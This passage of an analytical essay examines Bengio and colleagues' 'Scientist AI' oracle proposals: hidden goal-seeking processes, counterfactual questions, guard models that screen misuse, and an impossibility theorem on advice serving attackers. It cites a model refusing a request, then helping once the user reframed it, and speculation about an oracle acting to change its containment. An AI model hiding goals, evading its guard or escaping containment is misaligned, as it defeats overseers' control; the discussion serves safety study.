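The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends on the size of the two numbers, which the paper doesn't measure. The thirty errors also might not be independent, since one false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could cause all of them. Bengio and colleagues concede that a goal-seeking process could still be hidden in the network. They argue that it would have to either show up in the system's explanations or make coordinated errors that worsen its training score.

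An honest answer can still change the outcome it predicts. Borrowing from the counterfactual oracle, the 2025 proposal has people ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. The system works out this imaginary case from its causal theories, so no one has to erase any answers, but the answer is only as good as those theories. If the imaginary case contradicts the data, its probability is zero and the calculation divides by zero. Any number would then satisfy the training, and a hidden goal could influence which one the system gives, so the guard should reject such questions.

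The 2026 version also allows predictions that take their own effects into account. If several forecasts would each stay true once published, as in the newspaper's bank example, ordinary code outside the predictor would choose one using written rules that people can inspect. For the bank, it could select the 10% forecast as the safest. Whoever writes the rules would therefore decide what happens to the bank.

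### Who is asking

A predictor without goals will help anyone, and Bengio and colleagues mention users who might ask it to design a biological weapon or write propaganda to sway an election. They propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but they add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. Their 2026 safety argument does not cover misuse.

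Screening is difficult when a harmless and a harmful user ask for the same thing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) gives an everyday example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what tactics to expect, it listed them.

Mattsson and colleagues model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI with unlimited computing power advises them but can't tell them apart, so it gives both the same advice. The researchers prove that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can always work out his, provided he can calculate at least as well as she can and can also solve systems of linear equations. In almost all such games, the attacker's best strategy can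 be found from the defender's by solving a set of these equations, which is thought to be much easier than solving the original problem.

The theorem applies even to a perfectly honest oracle, so removing its goals does not help. But the harm it describes has a limit, because in these games a defender who plays her best strategy is guaranteed a certain average result however much the attacker knows. The advice does the most damage to those who never receive it or can't act on it, such as a hospital that has not yet fixed a software flaw the oracle has just explained to everyone.

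The oracle can sometimes help the defender more by saying less. In another of their games, with four equally likely situations, knowing the situation helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender averages 0.5 points, the same as with no advice. If it reveals the situation only when that helps her, she averages 0.75. But something has to decide whom to help. In LawZero's design, the predictor could not make that decision, so the guard and the people who set its rules would have to.

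Mattsson and colleagues also ask whether anyone could build an AI oracle, with Scientist AI as their main example. They doubt that it would remain single and isolated, since building one would suggest that others were possible. They ask why so capable a machine would not act directly or try to change its containment, and cite the 2012 study's warning that isolation offers little safety if the machine's aims differ from its users'. This passage is discussion, not part of the proof, and in asking about containment they assume a motive that Bengio's group is trying to keep out of the machine. Even if that group succeeds, an oracle that favours defenders would need some account of who deserves help, and its advice might let a defender sabotage the attacker and so become an attacker too. Access to such a machine would also be a form of power, as Bostrom had warned.

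### Competing with agents

Companies have already turned their answerers into agents because agents are worth more, and Bengio and colleagues expect commercial and military rivalry to keep driving this shift. They see no solution except international coordination. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer machine can provide many of the same benefits. It is plausible that one could do so in scientific research, where people already run the experiments, but less so in work that customers want a machine to finish by itself.

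Bengio and colleagues propose the guard for that kind of work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guard cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guard must be at least as capable as the system it watches. But then, the paper argues, there may be little reason to use the untrusted system, since the trusted one has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run.

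One reason is that the agent may belong to somebody else. A regulator could require a guard on a company's agent without any say in how the company built it. The objection is a good one for an owner who is free to choose, and the 2025 proposal partly accepts it. It suggests that stronger guarantees may require restrictions on the agent's own design, and that a good starting point would be a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guards attached. The conversion needs only the kind of loop that turns a chat assistant into an agent. The 2026 safety argument covers the predictor inside that loop, but not the resulting agent.
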